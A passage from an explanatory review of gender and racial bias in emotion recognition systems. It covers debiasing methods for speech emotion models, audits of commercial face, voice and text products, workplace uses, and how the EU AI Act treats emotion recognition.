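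- Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which trains on the error of whichever group currently has the highest. An adjusted version adds a term that grows as the group gets smaller, because a network can memorise a tiny group and then treat it as solved.
- Gap regularisation, the team's own proposal, which penalises gaps in true and false positive rates.
- BLIND, which trains a small network to guess the gender and gives less weight to clips where it succeeds.

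The other five methods don't use gender labels. A variant of BLIND uses a small network to predict whether the main model will be right. Low-variance regularisation pulls clips with the same emotion towards a common centre. Learning from Failure, SiH and DisEnt train a deliberately biased model alongside the main one, which then focuses on the clips that the biased model gets wrong.

Learning from Failure deliberately trains a biased model by multiplying each clip's usual update by the probability the model already gives the correct label, raised to the power 0.7. A clip with a probability of 0.9 keeps 93 per cent of its influence on training, and one with 0.1 keeps 20 per cent. The model therefore improves mostly on the clips that are already easy for it.

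These are the results with WavLM.

| Method | Needs gender labels | CREMA-D: F1 | True positive rate gap | MSP-Podcast: F1 | True positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Downsampling | Yes | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Reweighting | Yes | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Adjusted group DRO | Yes | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
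| Gap regularisation | Yes | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| BLIND, with labels | Yes | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| One adversary | Yes | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Three adversaries | Yes | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Low-variance regularisation | No | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| BLIND, without labels | No | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| DisEnt | No | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
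| SiH | No | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

Reweighting and downsampling shrank the gap most on both corpora. Reweighting did not visibly lower F1 on CREMA-D. On MSP-Podcast, it lowered F1 by six points with WavLM and five with XLSR, although the paper calls its F1 consistently comparable to that of ordinary training.

The paper's other claims also fit its results poorly. It names adjusted group DRO and Learning from Failure as the most robust methods. Adjusted group DRO reduced the true positive rate gap on both corpora with both pretrained models, and lowered F1 by at most three points. But Learning from Failure narrowed the CREMA-D gap only from 0.28 to 0.27 with WavLM, and left it at 0.25 with XLSR. In its conclusion, the paper prefers low-variance regularisation among the label-free methods, but with XLSR on MSP-Podcast that method widened the gap from 0.18 to 0.25.

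Without gender labels, no method brought the MSP-Podcast gap below 0.18 with WavLM, an improvement of at most 0.01. The gaps were smaller with XLSR, at 0.13 for DisEnt and 0.14 for Learning from Failure, but DisEnt's F1 fell from 0.41 to 0.36. The paper doesn't report the spread across repeated runs, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods mean little.

### Guessing the speaker's group

Developers often don't know speakers' demographic groups, and privacy rules may stop them from collecting this information. Lin, Chou and Lee therefore propose Implicit Demography Inference, which estimates the groups from the recordings and then uses them in a standard bias correction, such as reweighting.

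In one version, a pretrained model labels each speaker as a woman or a man, and it was correct for 94.4 per cent of CREMA-D clips. The other version requires no assumption about which traits matter. It passes each clip through ECAPA-TDNN, a network trained to tell speakers apart, and sorts the outputs into 16 groups of similar voices with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres.

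Averaged over four remedies, the true positive rate gap fell by 42 per cent with the recorded genders, 29 per cent with the guessed genders and 20 per cent with the voice groups. The parity gap fell by 36, 29 and 5 per cent respectively, and F1 fell by 4 to 5 per cent in each case. These averages come from the published version of the paper and match its individual results. An earlier version gave reductions of about 26 per cent in both gaps with the voice groups.

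Even at 94.4 per cent accuracy, the model's errors matter because the planted skew leaves so few happy men. If errors are equally common for both genders, the model would mistake about six of the 102 happy women for men and recognise nearly all five happy men. More than half of the clips that reweighting gives extra weight as happy men would then come from women. The same error rate would do less damage in a naturally skewed corpus, where the smaller group is not so small.

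The researchers tried between 2 and 32 voice groups and chose 16, apparently by comparing results on the same test data they used for their reported results, so the gain on a new corpus could be smaller.

They also measured gaps by race and age after training with 16 voice groups. The true positive rate gap fell by 17 per cent for race and 13 per cent for age, while the parity gap barely changed. They had planted a link only with gender, so these figures do not show that the method removes a shortcut based on race or age. The race figure is also uncertain because CREMA-D has so few Asian actors.

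### Changing the voice in easy clips

CO-VADA, a method from Tsai and colleagues, adds training clips in which a different voice expresses the same emotion. It requires neither gender labels nor changes to the emotion model.

1. The researchers train a first model with a loss of the kind that Learning from Failure uses, and stop once its macro-F1 passes a threshold, 0.5 for CREMA-D and 0.3 for MSP-Podcast.
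2. They measure this model's error on every training clip.
3. Within each emotion, they rank the clips by error. They call the half with the lowest errors "bias-guiding", on the assumption that these clips fit the dominant pattern, and the other half "bias-contrary".
4. They pair clips from the two halves at random. A voice conversion program, FreeVC, re-creates the easy clip in the voice of the hard one. The new clip keeps the easy clip's emotion label.
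5. They add the converted clips, about as many as the originals, and train a new model on everything.

If the easy happy clips come mostly from women and the hard ones from men, the additions should include clips of happy men. On CREMA-D, the true positive rate gap fell from 0.278 to 0.233 and the parity gap from 0.103 to 0.082, while F1 was almost unchanged (0.651 and 0.653).

An easy clip is not necessarily a biased one, since its emotion may just be obvious. Counting the clips also shows how little the sorting can achieve. Of the 252 angry clips in the training set above, 12 are women's. The hard half has 126 clips, so even if it contained all 12 women, at least 114 of the voices in it would be men's. About 24 of the 252 converted clips would then have a woman's voice, and women's share of the angry clips would rise from 4.8 to 7.1 per cent. The skew would go from 20 to 1 down to 13 to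 1. (This uses majority labels. The method also counts clips with a minority of votes for an emotion, so the exact figures differ.)

The team's own comparison supports this. When they paired clips at random, without sorting them into easy and hard, the gap fell to 0.240. Random conversion accounts for 0.038 of the total improvement of 0.045. Changing when they stopped the first model also made little difference. Thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7 gave gaps between 0.231 and 0.245, with no consistent trend. If the method depended on stopping the model while it relies on shortcuts, stopping late should have widened the gap.

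This is likely because conversion weakens the tie between an emotion and the particular voices expressing it, whichever clips the researchers convert. Conversion barely narrowed the gap for happiness (0.379 to 0.374), the emotion in the team's standard example of a shortcut. For fear, the gap fell from 0.279 to 0.229.

The method also assumes that a converted clip keeps its emotion. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* points out that speech mixes identity and emotion in one continuous signal. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, replacing the voice and style cut emotion recognition almost to chance. CO-VADA has some protection because it pairs clips with the same emotion label, so any tone that leaks from the hard clip should roughly suit that label. But conversion could still flatten the delivery, leaving bland clips labelled "angry" in the new training set.

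Tsai and colleagues did not ask listeners to rate the converted clips, so they have only indirect evidence that conversion preserved the perceived emotion. F1 held steady, and the method worked with three conversion programs, with gaps of 0.223 to 0.244. But F1 also did not rise when the number of clips doubled, which is consistent with the converted clips carrying little emotional information. Playing a few hundred of them to raters and comparing the votes with those for the originals would settle the question.

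### What the remedies cost

The three studies report the same results for ordinary training on the skewed CREMA-D data, so their remedies are directly comparable.

| Training on the 1:20 CREMA-D data | Macro-F1 | True positive rate gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.651 | 0.278 | 0.103 |
| CO-VADA | 0.653 | 0.233 | 0.082 |
| Reweighting by voice group | 0.642 | 0.237 | 0.091 |
| Reweighting by guessed gender | 0.647 | 0.197 | 0.071 |
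| Reweighting by recorded gender | 0.646 | 0.171 | 0.061 |
| Downsampling by recorded gender | 0.598 | 0.094 | 0.033 |
| Random guessing | 0.360 | 0.060 | 0.015 |

Knowing the speaker's gender matters more than the choice of label-free method. Even an imperfect guess at gender helps more than CO-VADA, and it lowers F1 by less than half a point. However, ordinary training on balanced CREMA-D data had an F1 of 0.68 and a gap of 0.10, which is better than all these remedies on F1 and nearly all of them on fairness. Collecting more clips of happy men therefore seems the better option where it is possible.

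A gender gap can narrow mainly because a model gets worse for one group. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (2025) studies a neighbouring task, detecting depression from recorded interviews, and does not plant a skew in the training data. In one of its models, sub-sampling the training data raised F1 for men from 0.582 to 0.589 but lowered it for women from 0.644 to 0.597. The paper's own method estimates the direct effect of the speaker's gender on a prediction and subtracts it, and the paper reports that this improves both accuracy and fairness.

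None of the three studies that planted a skew tested its repaired models on a corpus they weren't trained on. *Is It Still Fair?* ran this kind of test on models trained with reweighting, and the gender gap in recall on Mandarin podcasts did not shrink.

### Fairness between individual speakers

As Wagner and colleagues found, a model can treat women and men equally on average and still fail particular people. Chou, Chien and colleagues, in *An Inter-Speaker Fairness-Aware Speech Emotion Regression Framework*, therefore compared a penalty for differences between genders with penalties for differences between individual speakers. The penalty for k groups is

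(2/k) × Σ |average prediction for everyone − average prediction for group i|

For two groups of equal size, this is the difference between their averages. The researchers applied it to women and men, to individual speakers, and to clusters of similar voices for cases where the speakers are unknown. The table shows their results for valence on MSP-Podcast, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| | Agreement with raters | Difference between speakers | Difference between genders |
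|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' own scores | | 0.172 | 0.013 |
| Model without penalty | 0.259 | 0.285 | 0.009 |
| Penalty on gender | 0.255 | 0.283 | 0.022 |
| Penalty on voice clusters | 0.260 | 0.190 | 0.027 |
| Penalty on speakers | 0.266 | 0.179 | 0.028 |

The ordinary model exaggerated the differences between speakers. Penalising those differences brought them close to the level in the raters' scores, with no loss of agreement. A penalty on gender differences barely affected those between individual speakers. That comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers' tuning gave the gender penalty a tenth of the weight of the speaker penalty, and there was hardly any gender difference to remove.

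This criterion is demographic parity applied to individuals, and it has the same weakness. Some podcasters really are gloomier than others, so a model that rated everyone equally pleasant would be wrong. The differences between speakers in the model's scores therefore need to be compared with those in the raters' scores. If the model's differences are much smaller, the penalty was too strong.

The voice clusters worked on MSP-Podcast, where more than 80 per cent of speakers had all their clips in a single cluster. On IEMOCAP, a cluster typically held only about half of a speaker's clips, perhaps because the speaker embeddings also encode emotion. The cluster penalty increased the differences between speakers for arousal and dominance on IEMOCAP.

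Fairness constraints on groups and on individuals can also conflict, as Chien and Lee found when they removed the rater's gender. *Only Subsets Matters* (2026) presents a method meant to satisfy both. It reduces bias linked to the speaker's gender during training, then adjusts the predictions so that similar clips get similar results. Most clips benefited, but a small subset stayed hard to classify fairly. These clips had extreme or unusual ratings and highly variable sound, and a disproportionate number came from a few individuals. A remedy designed for women or men in general may therefore do little for someone who expresses emotion unusually.

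### Giving the model information about the speaker

The opposite approach is to give the model information about the speaker instead of hiding it. Systems that use the speaker's gender or age have often been more accurate, although Ihori, Yamane and colleagues (2025) note in *Few-shot Personalization via In-Context Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition* that it remains unclear which speaker characteristics help. As the worked example showed, part of such a gain can be specific to one corpus. None of the planted-skew studies gave the emotion model the speaker's gender as an input, so they don't show how much this would widen the gap.

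Personalised models use examples of the individual's own speech. Ihori and colleagues recorded 800 Japanese speakers, who each acted seven emotions 50 times while reading sentences unrelated to the emotion. They gave a speech language model a few labelled clips from a new speaker along with the clip to classify. The model had learned to use such examples in earlier training, and its weights stayed the same.

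| Labelled clips from the speaker | Average accuracy | Least accurate speaker | Most accurate speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 37.4% | 90.0% |
| One | 69.8% | 41.1% | 91.1% |
| Three | 73.2% | 44.6% | 94.9% |
| Seven, one per emotion | 75.7% | 47.1% | 95.7% |

Because every speaker performed every emotion equally often, neither gender nor identity could predict the label. The gain must come from interpreting the voice better, which should carry over to other settings. Example clips also helped when none showed the emotion in question. Six clips of other emotions raised accuracy to 74.0 per cent, but four neutral clips raised it to only 69.9 per cent.

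The gap between the best and worst speakers narrowed only slightly, from 53 to 49 points. The method also needs labelled emotional clips from each user, and a call centre has none for a new caller. The speakers were told to make their emotions as clear as possible, so accuracy on ordinary conversation would probably be lower.

Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller (2024), in *Enrolment-based personalisation for improving individual-level fairness in speech emotion recognition*, add sample clips from the new speaker to a conventional classifier and report that this improves results both on average and for individual speakers. Ihori and colleagues' method, in their tests, raised average accuracy from 55.0 to 62.6 per cent and accuracy on the worst speaker from 28.9 to 34.6 per cent.

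*Audio2Face-3D* (2025), which describes Nvidia's system for animating faces from speech, offers an option that takes less work. The system's emotion recogniser can take as input one neutral recording of the user, then two seconds of silence, then the clip to classify. This improved accuracy noticeably, though less than briefly retraining the model on one to three labelled clips per emotion. Adding new speakers to the training data helped much more than adding more clips from existing speakers.

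Personalisation can still leave the demographic shortcut in place. *Personalized Adaptation with Pre-trained Speech Encoders for Continuous Emotion Recognition* (Tran, Yin and Soleymani, 2023) adapts a model to a new speaker without labels from that speaker. The method finds training speakers who resemble the new one and uses the distribution of their labels to correct the predictions. On MSP-Podcast, it predicted valence better than other personalised methods. But the training speakers who sound most like a new female speaker are likely to be women. If the women in the corpus are mostly cheerful, the correction will push her scores towards cheerful regardless of what she expresses.

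## Deployed systems, the people they misread, and the law

Researchers can reweight the training data of an experimental model, but the buyer of a commercial product gets a finished model and usually no description of its training data. Outside auditors can only test the product on photographs, recordings or text and compare its scores for different groups.

### Two face services and 400 basketball players

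The best-known audit of this kind is Rhue's *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), which ran 400 official portraits of National Basketball Association players from the 2016–17 season through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. The players are men of similar age and build who wear similar clothes and look at the camera, so the portraits differ in fewer ways than pictures from the web. On average, Face++ rated Black players twice as angry as White players, and Face API rated them three times as contemptuous.

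Rhue tested whether the racial gap in scores arose because the Black players smiled less. She used coarsened exact matching, which here sorts the photographs into bands by how much the player is smiling and compares Black and White players only within a band. Face++ still rated Black players as angrier at every level of smiling. With Face API, the gap in contempt appeared when the expression was ambiguous and disappeared as the smile widened. Korb and colleagues found that people's stereotypes about sex also have the most influence when faces are ambiguous.

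*Emotion-reading tech fails the racial bias test* (Rhue, The Conversation, 2019) compares the scores two systems gave two basketball players. Face++ gave Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is White, similar smile scores of 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100. But it rated Collison 39.2 per cent happy and 27 per cent angry, and Hayward 59.7 per cent happy and 0.13 per cent angry. Face API rated both men happy, Collison at 93 per cent and Hayward at 98 per cent.

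The control for smiling has a weakness, because the smile scores come from the software under audit. If Face++ overestimates Black men's smiles, the matched players aren't smiling equally. A smile score also ignores the brow, which affects how angry a face looks. The headline ratios are hard to interpret without the underlying averages, since a threefold gap in contempt could be 0.3 per cent against 0.1. Khan and Stinson also point to the small test set and the division of players into only two races. The audit is good evidence that both services gave Black men more negative scores in 2018, but weaker evidence of how large the gap would be for other people.

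Microsoft stopped offering emotion inference in Face API to new customers on 21 June 2022 and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023. In its announcement, *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, Microsoft cited privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of emotion, and the difficulty of generalising the link between expression and feeling across regions and demographic groups. It didn't mention Rhue's audit. Microsoft also withdrew its estimates of gender, age and smiling, but kept the right to use these features in accessibility products such as Seeing AI, an app for blind people. The company behind Face++ seems to have announced no similar change.

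### Few audits of voice and text products

Independent audits of commercial voice tools are rare. The main one concerns Halo, a wristband that Amazon sold as a health device from 2020 and stopped supporting in 2023. Its Tone feature scored the wearer's speech for energy and positivity, each out of 100, and described it with adjectives such as "confident" or "hesitant". Amazon marketed the feature as a way to help people understand how they may sound to others.

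For *Gender and racial bias issues in a commercial "tone of voice" analysis system*, Holliday and Reed (2025) recorded 58 people from the American Midwest (17 Black women, 10 Black men, 16 White women and 15 White men) reading the same three passages. They calibrated the wristband to each voice, then played the recordings to it through a loudspeaker at a fixed volume and distance.

| | Black men | Black women | White men | White women |
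|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average energy score | 46.54 | 46.35 | 47.04 | 46.82 |
| Standard deviation | 3.49 | 3.93 | 3.23 | 3.45 |
| Adjectives given to this group only | Irritated (129 times) | Condescending (51) | None | Miserable (780), anxious (591), afraid (390) |

Positivity scores barely differed, at 50.4 for women and 50.2 for men. Holliday and Reed suspect that Halo calculated positivity from the words, which were the same for everyone.

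The energy gap is smaller than the paper reports. It gives effect sizes of 0.47 between Black and White men and 0.37 between Black and White women, but its averages and standard deviations give 0.15 and 0.13, as do its test statistics. The tests also treat more than 700,000 data points as independent, although they come from only 25 men in one comparison and 33 women in the other. The very small p-values are therefore weak evidence that another set of speakers would show the same gap.

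The differences in adjectives are more striking, but some rest on few uses. Halo called Black men "interested" 17,721 times and "irritated" 129 times, and one person's recordings could account for all 51 uses of "condescending". Holliday and Reed infer that the training data represented White men better because no adjective was used only for them, but Amazon published nothing about those data. Holliday and Reed also had no listeners rate the recordings, so people might have heard the same differences.

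For text, *Potential Pitfalls With Automatic Sentiment Analysis* tested services from Amazon and Google on sentences that mention sexual and gender identities. Amazon's confidence that a sentence was negative averaged 0.590 for female queer identities and 0.580 for male ones, a statistically significant but tiny difference. The audits of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and of speech assistants described earlier also covered a few commercial models, but these are general-purpose models, not sold to read emotion. Companies that sell emotion scores to employers have so far had very little outside testing.

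### Lower accuracy and stereotype

Unequal errors can harm people in two ways. A model may be less accurate for one group, with errors in all directions, or its errors may lean towards what a stereotype of that group predicts.

| Model's label | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Angry | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Sad | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Happy | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Fearful | 5 | 10 | 0 |

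Group B gets an unreliable service. Group C gets the same accuracy as group A, but the model labels four times as many of group C's neutral callers as hostile. An audit of accuracy alone would catch group B's problem but miss group C's. GPT-4o mini came close to group C's pattern on AAVE tweets. Its average precision and recall looked normal, but it found anger far too often.

Collecting more recordings from each group would probably help group B, but it would not help group C if the raters who label the new recordings share the stereotype.

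A small difference in scores can also become a large difference in treatment when someone applies a cut-off. Suppose an employer used Halo's energy scores to flag any utterance that would score in the lowest tenth for White men. If the scores followed normal curves with the averages and standard deviations above, the cut-off would be 42.9. The employer would flag 10 per cent of White men's utterances, 13 per cent of White women's, 15 per cent of Black men's and 19 per cent of Black women's. The wider spread of Black women's scores raises their percentage about as much as their lower average does.

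### Recorded use, predicted harm

Employers use emotion AI to monitor workers. Tech Brew reports that MetLife, an insurer, has for years monitored its call-centre agents' voices for energy, pace and tone, and that a coffee cup appears on the screen when an agent sounds tired. In 2026 Burger King began testing a headset that rates drive-through workers' friendliness. *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center* (Christl, 2023) describes employers who use recorded call data to rate, rank and discipline workers. *Emotion-tracking AI on the job* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2024) reports that more than half of large American employers use emotion AI to infer their employees' internal states, though a figure that high must depend on a broad definition of the term.

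Documented cases in which a group-linked emotion error caused someone to lose a job, pay or treatment are much harder to find. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI, lists Rhue's audit as an incident, but the audit measured scores on photographs and did not identify anyone harmed by a decision based on them. The scarcity of cases is weak evidence that harm is rare, because a call-centre agent who gets a low score for tone seldom knows what a colleague with another voice would have received for the same call.

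Researchers asked 395 American adults about hypothetical uses of emotion AI at work, and a third saw no benefit to themselves, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Emotion AI will not fix workplace*. Those who did see benefits still worried about privacy, their wellbeing and the power it would give employers. The Conversation's *Emotion-tracking AI on the job* explains that the team deliberately recruited extra people of colour, trans and nonbinary people, and people with mental illness. This sampling gives a better view of the groups most likely to be misread, but makes the raw percentages a poor estimate for all workers.

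Most of the remaining evidence comes from experiments that predict harm. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) is the closest to actual practice. Contact centres traditionally check under 5 per cent of calls by hand, but some now use language models instead, grading transcripts on questions such as whether the agent acknowledged the customer's concern. The researchers, who work for a company that develops such tools, took 3,000 real transcripts, changed details about the agent and counted how often 18 models changed a yes-or-no verdict.

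| Change to the transcript | Verdicts that changed, average of 18 models |
|---|---|
| Agent's name and pronouns, to change gender | 6.8% |
| Agent's name, to change ethnicity | 6.0% |
| Agent's name plus cues such as a few Spanish words | 9.7% |

Information about an agent's past performance had a larger effect than these changes, altering up to 16.4 per cent of verdicts. Instructions to be fair helped only modestly. The measure counts changes in either direction, so it shows that verdicts are unstable but does not show that women or Hispanic agents do worse. Some verdicts might also change if a model graded the same transcript twice, so the rate for each identity change has to be compared with that baseline. The questions are about the agent's conduct, so misread emotion accounts for only part of any effect.

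Experiments suggest that the direction of bias in hiring and promotion depends on whether a model receives audio or text. *The Model Hears You* (2025) gave audio language models interview clips with identical words in different voices. Promotion advice changed with the voice, and in some cases seemed to favour male-sounding ones. A system that transcribes the interview and passes on only the text would avoid this effect. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models* reports an experiment in which 11 models read résumés and interview transcripts with changed names and pronouns, and gave women and racial minorities slightly higher ratings. These experiments tested hiring judgements rather than emotion scores, but an interview tool that adds an emotion score would still be affected by voice, names and pronouns.

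*The Model Hears You* also tested whether a voice model would refuse to judge emotion at work. GPT-4o declined for 43.1 per cent of 174 workplace clips and answered for the other 99 or so. Its developer has since replaced the model, and the rate for current models may differ. The test shows that a general-purpose assistant can act as a workplace emotion recogniser even if it is not sold as one.

The evidence on health care is thinner. Holliday and Reed mention a firm that markets voice technology to diagnose depression, but its accuracy for different groups is unknown. *MedVoiceBias* (2025) compared the surgical recommendations of six audio models when they read a case and when they heard it in different voices. Most of the models identified the speaker's gender with at least 96 per cent accuracy, so they had the information to treat men and women differently. Surgery is very different from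 mental health care, however. Smirnov and colleagues give a more relevant warning, because their text classifiers misread men's posts more often than women's. A screening service built on such a classifier would probably overlook more men in distress, although nobody has documented this in a clinic.

The best record of users' own accounts comes from voice assistants, but it concerns misheard words, not misread emotions. *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* studied how African American users experience these errors. In one comparison that Holliday and Reed cite, commercial speech recognisers got 35 per cent of Black speakers' words wrong and 19 per cent of White speakers'. A tool that reads emotion from automatic transcripts would therefore have less accurate text for Black speakers, and the transcription errors could cause it to misread their emotions.

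### People missing from the tests

Groups that are scarce in the training data are usually scarce in the test data too, because developers take both from the same corpus. Suppose a test set of 2,000 clips contains 20 from people who stutter, and a model labels 80 per cent of the other clips correctly but only 10 of those 20. Its errors on the 20 clips lower its overall accuracy only from 80 to 79.7 per cent. A developer who checked those clips separately could say only that the model's accuracy for people who stutter is probably between 30 and 70 per cent. None of the corpora described earlier record who stutters, so a developer using them couldn't identify the clips to check.

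Outside audits can repeat the omission. The players in Rhue's study were all men, and Holliday and Reed recruited only native English speakers without speech or hearing impairments. That was a sensible way to isolate race and gender, but it means that neither internal tests nor outside audits cover people with a second-language accent or a speech impairment. Readers may then wrongly assume that the systems work well for them.

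### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has the most specific rules on emotion recognition. Recital 18, part of the law's explanatory introduction, defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, such as the face or voice. Detecting pain or fatigue doesn't count, and detecting a smile or a raised voice counts only if the system uses it to infer an emotion.

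Article 5(1)(f) of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act bans selling AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, putting them into service for that purpose, or using them. It makes an exception for medical and safety reasons (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 5*). Recital 44 gives therapeutic systems as an example (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, *AI Act Documents*). The ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

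Recital 44, discussed in Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025), also explains the ban. It lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as shortcomings of emotion recognition systems. Reliability, specificity and generalisability are three of the four conditions that Barrett and colleagues set for inferring a feeling from a face. The recital adds that these systems may lead to discrimination, and that workers and students are in a weak position to resist them.

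Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention biometric data, but the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 apply the ban only to systems that use it, based on the Act's definition of emotion recognition. The guidelines treat keystrokes, posture and movement as biometric data, but not the content of written text. According to the Commission's examples in CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, a call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but it may track its customers' emotions. An employer may not use emotion recognition in recruitment. The guidelines are not binding, and HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* notes that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

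| Use in the European Union | Position |
|---|---|
| Inferring an employee's or applicant's emotions from voice or face | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Inferring a customer's emotions from voice or face | Allowed, with high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |
| Inferring an employee's emotions from written text | Outside the ban, but high-risk if the employer uses it to evaluate staff |
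| Inferring a customer's emotions from written text | Outside the emotion rules |

High-risk systems carry extra duties. The category includes permitted emotion recognition systems (recital 54) and AI that employers use to recruit, promote, monitor or evaluate people, whatever data it analyses (recital 57). The employment provision therefore covers some text-based systems that the emotion recognition rules miss. Under recital 53, however, a system that doesn't materially influence decisions may fall outside the category unless it profiles people. A vendor might argue that this exception covers a prompt such as "this caller is frustrated" because it only assists the agent.

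Providers of high-risk systems must look for biases likely to lead to discrimination and correct them. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the National Law Review. The amendment attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and arrangements for supervision. The Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026 (Fisher, 2026, *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?*). They require companies to tell people when an emotion recognition system is analysing them.

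The amendment also removes an obstacle to testing. Race and health are among the types of personal data that European law protects most strictly, and the original Act let only providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. Recital 9 of the amendment extends this permission to companies that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. A company could therefore record callers' ethnicity to audit its text tool, which the emotion rules don't cover, but it would still have to persuade callers to supply the information.

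The United States has no equivalent ban. Fisher describes its rules as fragmented across privacy, biometric, consumer-protection, employment and discrimination law. A worker who suspected that an emotion score was biased would therefore normally have to show that it led to unlawful discrimination, and few workers can see their colleagues' scores.

### Prohibition or audited use

The main argument for prohibition is that nobody can verify the output. An employer can check a sales forecast against actual sales, but can check a score for "negative tone" only against other people's impressions. If the raters who labeled the data share a stereotype, a model that learned it will pass an audit based on their labels. Workers also have little power to refuse, and an accurate system could still harm them. Rhue, in comments to the Smith Brain Trust (2022), cites research suggesting that African Americans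 often have to exaggerate positive emotion before others see them as equally pleasant. A friendliness score would make that exaggeration part of how workers are evaluated.

Defenders of audited use reply that the alternative is human judgement, which has the same stereotypes and is harder to inspect. Ani Huang of the CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, calls AI "a new tool for an existing practice" in HRD's *Can AI really measure how your employees feel?*. Fisher gives examples of customers who might reach a skilled person faster if a system noticed their distress, such as a bereaved person closing an account or someone reporting a disputed transaction. Fisher adds that accent, disability, background noise or a naturally loud voice could mislead the same system.

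Some of the benefits may not require reading emotion from voices or faces. NYU Tandon's *Your Call Center Rep Is Emotionally Exhausted* describes a study of 18 agents in a South Korean city government's call centre, who rated their own stress after more than 7,400 calls. Records of when each call began, how long it lasted and whether it ended in a complaint predicted those ratings better than heart rate and movement did. Because the agents rated themselves, outside raters' stereotypes could not affect the labels. But with 18 agents, the study is too small to show whether such predictions work equally well for women and men or for older and younger workers.

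An audit doesn't have to rely on raters either. Shamsaie and Modarressi propose a test that an outsider can run on a closed product. The auditor submits pairs of recordings with the same words and speaking style in different voices, and measures how far apart the responses are on a scale where 0 means identical. The auditor then subtracts the distance between responses to two renderings of the same voice, which is noise, and divides the result by the noise-corrected distance for pairs in which only the words differ. If changing the voice moves the response by 0.06, re-rendering it by 0.04 and changing the words by 0.54, the result is (0.06 − 0.04) / (0.54 − 0.04), or 0.04. To test whether accuracy differs between groups, Shamsaie and Modarressi reassign whole voices between the groups at random, which avoids counting one speaker's many clips as independent evidence, as the Halo analysis did.

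A product could pass this test and still be wrong about what people feel, so passing addresses the objection about unequal treatment but not the one about validity. The case for a ban is therefore strongest at work, where an employer can act on a score that neither side can verify. For customers, the case for audited use is stronger than the case for a ban if a wrong guess does little harm, such as when it only shortens the wait for a human agent. If the system decides who gets a refund or a fraud check, the customer is in much the same position as the worker.

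The European boundary between biometric data and text fits this reasoning poorly. The strongest evidence of racial error in current kinds of emotion model concerns written AAVE, and the ban does not cover text. Under the Commission's interpretation, a company could apparently avoid the ban by replacing a prohibited voice monitor with software that transcribes its agents' calls and scores only the words. The scores would no longer depend on pitch or timbre, but they could still depend on the agents' dialect.
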